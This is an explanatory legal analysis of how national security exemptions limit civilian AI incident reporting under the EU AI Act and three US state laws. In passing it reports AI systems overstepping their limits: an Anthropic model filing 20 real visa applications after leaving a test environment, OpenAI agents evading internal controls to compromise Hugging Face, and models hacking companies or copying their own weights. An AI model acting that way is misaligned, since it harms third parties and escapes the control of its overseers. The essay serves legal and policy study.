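# National security exemptions in civilian AI incident reporting laws

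## What the reporting laws require and how national security limits them

An AI incident report notifies an authority of an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim define an incident as any event that harmed people, property or the environment, or could have. In the practice they describe, companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an event can report it to an institution with some responsibility for AI products.

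Much AI incident reporting is voluntary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) surveys several public collections of incidents, including the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from anyone. Since 2024, however, the EU and three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to a civil authority. Each of these laws also includes limits for national security, and the effects of those limits differ considerably.

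### What regulators hope to learn

Incident reporting is meant to catch failures that testing misses. Before release, a developer tests a model for the failures it has thought of, but real use produces others, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Automated monitoring after release also misses some incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that they cite, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of incidents.

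The EU reporting duty is meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). California's legislature gave a more specific reason in SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It found that timely reports allow the government to "monitor, assess, and respond" when a model turns out to have capabilities that threaten the public. New York's legislature borrowed this finding almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, but kept only "monitor" of the three verbs.

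*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also sees a longer-term purpose in SB 53, interpreting it as an attempt to produce the evidence governments lack when deciding when to regulate AI. The paper describes an evidence dilemma in which a government that regulates early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks.

A single incident report is of limited use for finding patterns. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. A dozen similar reports from different developers would suggest a common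 weakness in how AI agents handle the boundary of a test environment, and Hoefer expects a body of reports to reveal such patterns.

Anthropic told the government about the visa forms itself. On the facts Hoefer gives, it does not appear to have been required to do so under any of the four laws, because nobody was harmed. Mandatory reporting mostly applies only once harm has occurred, so most near misses (events that could have caused reportable harm but did not) fall below the threshold. This gap is unrelated to national security, but outsiders cannot tell whether an incident went unreported because it fell below the threshold or because of a national security exemption.

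### The four laws

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. One applies to companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market, which the Act calls providers. High-risk systems are those in sensitive uses such as hiring or policing, or in certain products already covered by EU safety law. Providers must report serious incidents, which the Act defines as incidents or malfunctions that lead to listed harms such as death or disruption of critical infrastructure. They normally report to a market surveillance authority, the national civil regulator for such products.

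The other EU duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must report to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also covers providers from outside the EU that place systems or models on the EU market.

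*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) compares the three American laws and shows that they share a template. All three apply to frontier developers, meaning people or companies that train a foundation model (a broad, adaptable model of the kind behind chatbots) with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident, one of which is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of a listed kind will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

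| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority; for some systems, the AI Office | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, by type of system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
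| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |

Only two of these five duties are binding in December 2026. One is the EU duty for general-purpose models, whose obligations began in August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The other is California's, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March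 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) dates the Illinois signing to 6 July 2026.

That same month, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It also redirected some reports about those systems to the AI Office, for instance where one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it.

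The reports these offices receive may contain little detail. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally at the time. Members of the public can also file reports (California Governor's Office, 2025). By statute, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

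### Five devices behind one phrase

"National security exemption" can refer to any of five legal devices.

1. A scope exclusion takes a use, actor or risk outside the law, so that no duty to report arises. Example: the EU AI Act leaves out AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.
2. A confidentiality exemption keeps a report from the public although the developer must still file it. Example: critical safety incident reports in California are exempt from the state's Public Records Act.
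3. Redaction allows a developer to black out parts of a document that it has to publish. Example: a New York developer may cut from its published safety framework whatever it needs to cut to protect US national security.
4. Limits on passing reports between agencies restrain the office that already holds a report. Example: California's officials must "strongly consider" national security risks when they send a report to the legislature or the federal government.
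5. Substitution by a federal standard lets a developer follow a federal rule in place of the state's. Example: California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal reporting rule as equivalent even if that rule sends nothing to California.

The widest gap is between a scope exclusion and a confidentiality exemption. If criminals set loose an AI agent that runs without human supervision, breaks into a power company's network and does $2 billion of damage, the developer of the underlying frontier model must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Journalists can't get that report through a records request, but officials review it and may send it to other agencies. From 2027, officials must also cover the incident in an anonymised annual summary for the legislature and the governor, leaving out anything that would compromise national security.

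Suppose the agent was part of a lawful federal operation. All three state laws do not count risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" as catastrophic risks. Unless the event qualifies on some other ground (say, the developer lost control of the model and someone was injured), the developer does not have to report it to the state. Without a report, officials have nothing to review or forward, the annual summary omits the attack, and a later legislature has nothing to unseal.

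Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects to this exclusion because lawful federal activity can still endanger health, and cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. The objection seems right, since incident reports are supposed to be about safety and lawfulness is a poor proxy for it. But besides protecting secrecy, a legislature may leave out conduct that it has no power to regulate, and a state has little power over the federal government.

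Redaction applies to the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish, not to incident reports, which aren't published. The developer, not the state, makes the redactions. It must describe their character and justification as far as the security concern permits, and keep the full text for five years. In Illinois, redaction can also keep information from the regulator. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an independent auditor sees the unredacted material, but the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report.

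Substitution is harder to classify because its effect depends on the federal rule. A developer may file a report with the federal government that California officials never see, which for them comes close to a scope exclusion. New York avoids this by requiring the developer to send the state a copy at the same time. In September 2026, there was little federal reporting that could replace state reporting. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no federal system that generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. The White House only began to design a reporting process the following month.

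### Weapons-relevant incidents

All five devices matter most for weapons-relevant incidents, which are events in which an AI system helps make or use a weapon, conducts a cyberattack, or reveals that it could do either. None of the four laws uses this term, which covers three rather different kinds of event.

One kind of incident is help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, such as a chatbot that walks a user through a step in making a nerve agent. The state laws name this kind directly and set the threshold at "expert-level assistance". The developer may well see the conversation but never learn what the user did next. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies this as a recurring problem for laws that require reporting only after harm is confirmed, because the harm happens outside the developer's systems and no single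 actor can see both the help and its result.

Cyberattacks are the kind of incident with the clearest recent record. According to Merken and Scarcella, OpenAI said in July 2026 that rogue AI agents had got past its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of the AI startup Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. National security rules are relevant even though neither case involved a state or an army, because a full account of such an attack describes intrusion methods that work.

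The remaining kind is the failure of an AI system in military use, for example target-recognition software that mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher. Such a failure often matters outside the armed forces too if the system is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military or security purposes. If an army and a hospital run the same underlying model, a fault that first appears in the army's copy may also be in the hospital's.

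That is the main reason for civil authorities to want reports of weapons-relevant incidents, including some that occur in military use. Two concerns, which are easily confused, weigh against such reporting. States need to protect military secrets, such as what a system does, where it operates and how an enemy could fool it. They also need to protect dangerous detail, which can come from an entirely civilian incident. A careful report on the nerve-agent conversation might repeat the chemistry, or the wording that got past the model's safeguards. Hoefer observes that incident reports become more sensitive as they become more useful. He is concerned with lawsuits and prosecutors, but the point applies at least as well to weapons.

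Dangerous detail in a report is a reason to restrict who reads it, and a confidentiality exemption can do that while withholding little from the authority itself. California's law already allows only staff with a specific need to know to read reports on developers' internal use of their models. Military secrets are harder to handle because a state emergency office may have no lawful way to receive classified material, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

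National security can also be a reason to require reporting. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", alongside civilian nuclear power and aviation, and calls for mandatory incident reporting to counter threats to national security. On that view, the government needs the report in any case, and the dispute is over which part of the government should receive it. The EU AI Act does not apply to exclusively military uses of AI, so its reporting requirements don't cover them.

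## When the EU AI Act excludes a military or national security use

Under Article 2(3), as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, the Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Placing on the market means offering a system in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying it for first use, including when an authority builds a system and runs it itself.

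*Recital 24*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, helps explain the exclusion in Article 2(3). Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also include a short section on the exclusion, though they do not bind courts. The guidelines mainly cover uses of AI that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, but Article 2(3) applies to the whole Act, so the Commission's reading of it should hold for incident reporting too.

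### Four questions to ask about a system

1. Is the purpose military, defence or national security? If not, the exclusion is irrelevant.
2. Is that the only purpose? A further, civilian purpose brings the system under the Act.
3. Has anyone marketed the system or put it into service in the EU? If not, what counts is how people in the EU use its output.
4. Has anyone since used the system for something else? If so, the Act applies to that use.

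The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, judged by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. The draft covers which systems are high-risk, not the exclusion in Article 2(3), but a regulator would probably read the same documents just as sceptically when applying the exclusion. A company that labels its product "defence use only" and then demonstrates it to police forces might therefore not qualify.

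Whether the Act excludes a use depends on its purpose, regardless of who operates the system. States contract out much of their security work to companies, and the Commission gives the example of a private operator that runs live biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces) for an intelligence agency. The Act does not apply to that use. If the exclusion depended on the operator, the contractor would have to follow the Act while an intelligence officer doing the same job would not, and armies would be exempt in everything they do. The Act does cover soldiers' use of a drone's recognition software to look for flood survivors, because Recital 24 lists humanitarian purposes among those within the Act's scope.

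Most disputes are likely to be about the word "exclusively". If a provider markets a system for both national security and police work, the system falls under the Act and the provider must make it comply. But an intelligence agency that buys the system can use it for national security without following the Act. In an interview for *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University said that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. That is true of the Act's articles, but Recital 24 addresses such systems without using the term "dual-use".

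Whether a system is on the EU market matters because the Act also covers foreign companies whose systems never enter the EU, if their output is used there. Suppose an American firm uses AI to analyse satellite images on its own servers and sends the results to a European defence ministry. Article 2(3) excludes this from the Act as long as the ministry uses the results only for defence. If the ministry passes them to the customs service to catch smugglers, the exclusion no longer applies.

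Under Recital 24, a military system loses its exclusion when someone uses it, even temporarily, for civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement or public security purposes. Whoever puts it to the new use must first check that it complies with the Act. The Act does not cover an army's use of a civilian system, modified or not.

The AI Act's exclusion is wider than the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. Military or national security use alone can exclude an AI system from the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act's exclusion covers products "developed or modified exclusively" for national security or defence, in the text that Springlex (2024) reproduces. An ordinary router stays under the Cyber Resilience Act when an army buys it, because nobody developed or modified it for the army.

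### One system, three sets of customers

Suppose a company in Toulouse trains software to detect people and vehicles in drone footage, and sells it only to the French army. The Act does not cover research before marketing in any field, as the European Commission's *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025) restates for defence, and the software remains outside the Act after the sale because its only purpose is defence. If the software mistakes a group of farmers for an armed unit and people die, the Act does not require the company to report it.

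The Act applies if the army lends its drones to a civil protection agency for a week of forest fires. The agency is then using the drones' software for a civilian purpose, and the agency itself must ensure that the software complies before the first flight. It probably could not do this in an emergency, because the software's maker never had to write the documentation that the Act requires.

If the company also sells the same software to the border police, the software becomes a dual-use system and the company must make it comply with the Act. It would probably also count as high-risk, because it detects people at a border, and the duty to report serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems. Software that recognised only lorries might be covered by the Act without that duty. The border police must follow the Act's rules for users, but the army need not. It is less clear whether the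 company must report a failure that occurs while the army is using the software. The company is the provider of a system that the Act covers, which suggests that it must. The words "in so far" suggest that it need not, because the Act excludes the army's use. The second reading seems better, but neither the recital nor the guidelines settle the question.

Article 2(3) does not prevent a company from making a separate edition of its system for the army. The Act would exclude that edition because its purpose would be exclusively military, even if it shared most of its code and all of its faults with the civilian edition.

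In the last variant, the company sells its software to forestry firms and building contractors, and an army adopts it two years later. The Act does not cover the army's use, but the company's obligations towards everyone else continue, because the words "in so far" in the article confine the exclusion to the army's use. The final sentence of Recital 24, read alone, might suggest otherwise. Under that sentence, a civilian system that someone uses for military purposes "should not fall within the scope" of the Act, so a single military purchase would end the protection of every civilian user.

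These examples all concern AI systems, the finished products that people use. The exclusion refers only to systems, whereas the Act's exclusions for scientific research and for work before release cover "AI systems or AI models". The difference matters in December 2026 because the only EU incident reporting duty in force applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. As worded, the exclusion does not release such a provider from its duties for a model when an army builds a targeting system on it. The Act would probably still not apply to a model that a state built purely for its own intelligence service, because another sentence of Article 2(3) leaves member states' powers over national security unaffected.

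### What the treaty reserves and what the Court allows

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security solely to each member state, and Recital 24 of the AI Act cites this article to justify the exclusion. The Act is based mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and a few of its rules on police use are also based on the EU's power to legislate on data protection.

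The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how far Article 4(2) protects a state from EU law in two judgments on 6 October 2020. In *Privacy International*, the United Kingdom had required telecoms companies to pass communications data in bulk to its intelligence agencies. In *La Quadrature du Net*, France and Belgium had required such companies to keep records of who contacted whom, and from where. The Court rejected the governments' argument that national security put these measures beyond EU law. It accepted that each state defines its own essential security interests, but held that acting to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". The measures fell under EU law because they imposed obligations on private companies, and an EU directive regulates how those companies handle data. That directive would not have applied if the states had intercepted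 the messages themselves and imposed nothing on the companies.

The AI Act's exclusion covers companies too. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the clause therefore conflicts with the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act. This seems too strong, because the Court was deciding how far an existing directive reached. It did not hold that every EU law must cover companies that work on national security, and a legislature with the power to regulate something can usually choose not to. But the argument has some force, because that directive also had a security exclusion, and the Court read it narrowly. The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" in the AI Act seems intended to prevent another narrow reading, and no court has yet ruled on whether it does.

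Two 2026 opinions by advocates general, who advise the Court before it rules but do not bind it, follow the 2020 approach. One concerns Elisa Eesti, an Estonian telecoms provider that applied in 2022 to use Huawei equipment in its networks. The authorities considered the equipment a security risk because of its manufacturer. According to a CJEU press release, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta accepted that a state may exclude equipment on this ground, but only if the measure is proportionate. Jones Day's *EU Court to Clarify EU Boundaries on National Security Measures* (2026) describes the review she proposes as strict.

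The other opinion is about two companies that Lithuania excluded from public contracts, one for cars and one for railway equipment, because of their foreign ties. According to the CJEU's *Avocat général Biondi : l'exclusion des marchés publics* (2026), a state alone assesses what its national security needs, and its security body may bind other authorities. But that body must look at the individual case and give reasons, and the company must be able to challenge the decision in court.

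Neither case involves AI, and they may be of limited help to someone contesting an exclusion from the AI Act. EU law governs telecoms and procurement, so a court can ask whether a security measure in those fields goes further than necessary. But if a system's only purpose really is national security, Article 2(3) excludes it from the AI Act altogether. The state is then not departing from any rule in the Act, so the question of proportionality doesn't arise. A court could ask only whether the stated purpose was genuine and the sole one.

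Hungarian immigration cases suggest that states may drop some national security claims rather than give reasons for them. *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes a system in which security agencies classified a foreigner as a threat and neither the person nor the immigration authority learned why. In 2022 the Court ruled in an asylum case, *GM*, that the applicant must hear at least the essence of the grounds, and that showing the secret file to a judge is not enough. Hungarian courts then ordered new procedures. In several of them, the agencies issued new opinions finding that the person was no longer a risk, instead of disclosing their reasons. Matevžič, who works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which brought cases of this kind, sees a pattern of obstruction. Another explanation is that the agencies gave up the finding to protect their sources.

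A similar demand is less likely under the AI Act because a developer that believes its system is excluded files nothing. Outsiders may never learn that there was anything to contest, whereas a person who loses a residence permit has a decision to challenge.

### Where national security ends and policing begins

A court that looked into a system's purpose would have to decide what counts as national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the CJEU defined it as the interest in protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, which includes preventing and punishing acts that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. The European Commission adds, based on later judgments, that national security does not include road safety or the organisation of the courts.

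EU law defines public security much as it defines national security, as involving serious threats to a fundamental interest of society, including threats to essential public services and to the survival of the population. The Court distinguishes the two by the nature and seriousness of the threat, and treats a danger to national security as different from the general and permanent risk of unrest and from ordinary serious crime. Vogiatzoglou, on Verfassungsblog, interprets this as partly a distinction of time, since a national security threat is present or foreseeable while a public security risk is always there. A company cannot apply that test when it puts a product on the market, because it does not know which threats its customers will face.

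The Act applies to law enforcement but excludes national security. It counts preventing threats to public security as law enforcement, so it covers a police force that uses AI to track a suspected bomber, but not an intelligence service that tracks the same suspect to protect national security. Some bodies do both kinds of work, such as France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, which also has police powers to investigate crimes for the courts. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* says that developers do not build separate tools for investigating a drug gang and a bomb threat. Digital rights groups including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch endorsed the paper while the Act was still in draft.

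The Act applies to software that a secret service uses both for national security and to investigate ordinary crime, because that software fails the exclusivity test. To enforce the Act, however, a regulator would have to find out about the ordinary criminal investigations, and the service may be the only one that knows the software is used for them.

The Commission says the Act covers the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. It does not give a reason, but the treaty reserves national security to the member states, and an EU agency is not one. Peacekeeping is harder to classify. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked whether a force that uses biometric identification on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission has a military purpose. Recital 24 lists humanitarian use as civilian, which settles the question for humanitarian missions, but it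 does not mention peacekeeping.

For now, the decision on whether a use is excluded falls mostly to providers, who classify their own systems, and to the national authorities that supervise them. They have little past practice to guide them. The Act's bans, which seem especially likely to prompt arguments about national security, took effect in February 2025. A year later, no authority had announced any action to enforce them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

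### How the clause grew during the negotiations

The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no exclusion for national security. The member states added one in the Council of the EU that autumn, under Slovenia's presidency. The Council, the Parliament and the Commission agreed the final wording in the last stage of their talks.

| Version | AI systems outside the Act |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal | Those developed or used exclusively for military purposes |
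| Slovenian compromise text | Those developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes |
| Final Act | Those marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of entity is involved |

Adding national security broadened the clause considerably. Armed forces are fairly easy to identify and mostly work away from the public. National security also covers intelligence services that operate at home, among the people the Act is supposed to protect, and often use tools similar to those of the police.

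Vogiatzoglou, on Verfassungsblog, traces the reference to private entities to a proposed regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. After the 2020 judgments, governments wanted that regulation to include an exclusion covering both public and private bodies. The proposal stalled, and almost the same wording then appeared in the AI Act. If this is right, the drafting had as much to do with an older dispute over telecoms data as with AI.

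The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law proposed replacing "military purposes" in the Slovenian text with a narrower reference to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It also proposed dropping the general exclusion for national security, so that a state would have to show in each case that an exemption was necessary and proportionate. The legislators adopted neither change.

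### The case for the exclusion and the case against it

Governments make two main arguments for the exclusion, both of which appear in Recital 24. The first is that the treaty leaves national security to the member states, so a law about the internal market should not cover it. The second is that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. For national security, the recital refers instead to the special needs of such work and the national rules that already govern it.

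The competence argument is strong against attempts to tell an intelligence service whom it may watch, but weaker against rules for the products the service buys. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law stresses that the Act's requirements are basic, mostly that a system be accurate, robust and secure, and that they leave security policy to the states. A government could reply that a reporting duty differs from an accuracy rule because a report can reveal military secrets. That risk justifies caution about who receives the report and what it contains, but it doesn't justify exempting the system from the accuracy rule.

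The law of armed conflict requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, and many states have a treaty duty to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Neither rule requires anyone to tell a civil authority that a recognition system has failed, or to warn a hospital that runs the same model. The argument from international law also does not cover an intelligence service that monitors its own country in peacetime. The recital does not use it for that purpose, so the exclusion for national security has to rely on national rules, which differ between member states.

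Military AI is still subject to rules. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence systems go through procurement, certification and operational standards that are in effect mandatory. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX doubted that these were enough, because military systems keep changing and would need continuous checks before anyone could rely on them in civilian life. The standards Gambula described may well produce reliable weapons, but the results of applying them stay inside the defence ministry.

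Critics also expect governments to apply the exclusion too broadly. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law cites Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that was nominally for national security only. According to the Center, police forces allegedly used it too, and it led to large-scale human rights violations. Under the Act's final wording, police use of such a tool would be covered if the tool counted as an AI system. Pegasus therefore illustrates a problem with enforcement more than a flaw in the exclusion's text, because it took outside investigators to find out who was using the software.

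In a Verfassungsblog article from December 2024, Vogiatzoglou otherwise sides with the critics but thinks the exclusion may matter less in practice than they fear. Security agencies depend on commercial developers, and to use the exclusion, a developer would have to maintain one product that complies with the Act and another that doesn't, which might not be profitable. The economics have shifted since then. In June 2025 the European Commission described a plan to let member states raise up to €800 billion for extra defence spending over four years. With that much money available, a separate military version looks like a more reasonable investment, especially for software, which is cheap to copy.

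Data protection law offers some protection where the AI Act does not. Vogiatzoglou argues that data protection law's national security exclusion, as the Court reads it, covers only purely governmental activity. Data that a company collected would therefore stay under EU rules even when a secret service later analyses it. The European Convention on Human Rights has no national security exclusion. These laws can give a remedy to people wronged by a state, but they add little to incident reporting. Data protection law requires notice of personal data breaches, which do not include errors such as software mistaking a civilian lorry for a missile launcher.

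The most practical objection is that checking compliance when a system moves from military to civilian use is too late. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights network EDRi told Besliu that regulators can no longer fully examine at that point how the developer collected its data and trained the system. Companies already work in both areas. Indra, a Spanish firm that leads a €13.5 million EU-funded project on defending military networks against cyberattacks, markets an AI product called IndraMind for defence and for civil infrastructure. Besliu also found that no EU institution has authority to track AI systems from the European Defence Fund after a project ends. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that".

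A civil agency that takes over a military system must check that the system complies with the Act, but under Article 2(3) nobody had to report its earlier failures to a civil authority. The agency can ask the army about those failures, but the Act does not require the army to answer.

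## What must be reported in the EU and who may see it

A system covered by the EU AI Act can fail badly without anyone having to report it, because the Act's two reporting duties are narrow. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk.

### Which harms count

Under Article 3(49), an AI system's failure counts as a serious incident if it causes one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

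- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The fullest explanation of these terms is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* of September 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, comments closed on 7 November 2025 and the final version was to apply from 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that there was still no final version when the Omnibus appeared in July 2026. None seems to have followed since. The draft is unfinished, with several lists that end in a bracketed ellipsis and only one line on the Commission's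 own role.

The draft defines a malfunction as any failure to perform as the provider intended or as the technical documentation specifies. Misclassifications, drops in accuracy and temporary downtime all qualify, but the provider has to report them only if they lead to one of the four harms. A failure counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, for example when software misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on the result chooses the wrong treatment.

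The European Commission would then narrow the test by counting only harm that arises when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Article 3(49) contains no such limit. This matters for weapons-relevant incidents because many of them begin with misuse. A provider could dispute whether it should have foreseen an attacker's method, and its argument would be stronger if the attack was more inventive.

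The threshold is lower for property damage than for infrastructure disruption. Damage to property is serious if it leaves the property unfit for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price, so a wrecked delivery van might qualify. A disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible. The draft's examples include a disabled power substation that would take years to replace and lost records that nobody can reconstruct. A cyberattack that blacked out a region for three days but left the equipment intact would not qualify under (b), although deaths during the blackout could qualify under (a).

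Under Article 73(9), providers of certain high-risk systems that already have an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission applies this to all high-risk AI used to run electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure. It reasons that those sectors already report disruptions under two directives, one on cybersecurity (NIS2) and one on the resilience of critical entities. NIS2 requires an early warning to a national cybersecurity response team or other competent authority within 24 hours. A civil body would therefore learn of a grid failure, but the AI regulator might not.

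This reading seems too broad. Article 73(9) depends on whether the *provider* has an equivalent duty, and a software firm that sells to a grid operator may have none. The draft is also inconsistent on this point. Under another passage, a provider that learns of a customer's NIS2 report should treat the event as a serious incident if the provider's system caused it and the disruption is irreversible.

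### From the failure to the regulator

Suppose that, after Article 73 begins to bind the Toulouse company, the border police search a river with its drone software, which the army also uses. The software misses a man in the water, and he drowns.

The border police are the deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system. They must immediately inform the company, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the company does not answer within another 24 hours, the police take over its reporting duties. Article 26(5), which sets out the deployer's duty, lets law enforcement authorities leave out sensitive operational data. For example, the police might tell the company that its software missed a swimmer in poor light without saying what the operation was for.

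The company reports to the authority of the member state where the incident happened. For border and police systems, this must be the data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions of independence. The deadline depends on the harm, according to *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The table also gives the deadlines for general-purpose models in the Code of Practice, which model providers can sign voluntarily.

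| Event | Article 73 | Code of Practice, first report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (harm to collective interests across several member states) | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
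| Other listed harms | 15 days | 15 days |

The deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm or probably did, or, where someone has died, as soon as it suspects so. It can send an incomplete report first. The time limits run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The draft guidance mentions both in a passage on the two-day limit, but only the provider where it sets out the ten-day limit. If the article's wording prevails, a police force that deploys the system and is slow to tell the provider about an incident could use up most of the provider's ten days.

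After reporting, the company has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The European Commission lists software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to watch for. This could complicate an urgent fix to a dangerous fault, although the company only has to give notice first.

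The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which under EU product law can include a recall. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident infringed fundamental rights, the authority informs the national bodies that protect those rights.

When one company makes both a system and the model it is built on, the report usually goes to the AI Office instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, requires the AI Office to pass the relevant information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If such a system, made by an American company with a representative in Ireland, kills someone in Poland, the AI Office must send the information to Ireland. Polish authorities may learn of it through ordinary cooperation between authorities,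 but this rule does not require anyone to tell them.

### The duty for general-purpose models

Article 55, as quoted by act legal, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days and does not list any harms.

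Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models, as the European Commission acknowledges in its draft. For models, the draft refers providers to the Commission's separate guidelines on their obligations and to Commitment 9 in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 and a reporting template that November. Signing the Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55.

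Signatories agree to look for incidents beyond their own logs, such as in police reports, news coverage and research papers, and to make it easy for users and downstream companies to report problems. Their reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and any safeguards that failed. Signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the records for at least five years.

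The Code's most important addition is a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. These breaches must be reported even if no one is injured. The Code is not law, so it is less certain that Article 55 itself requires such reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face compromise, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

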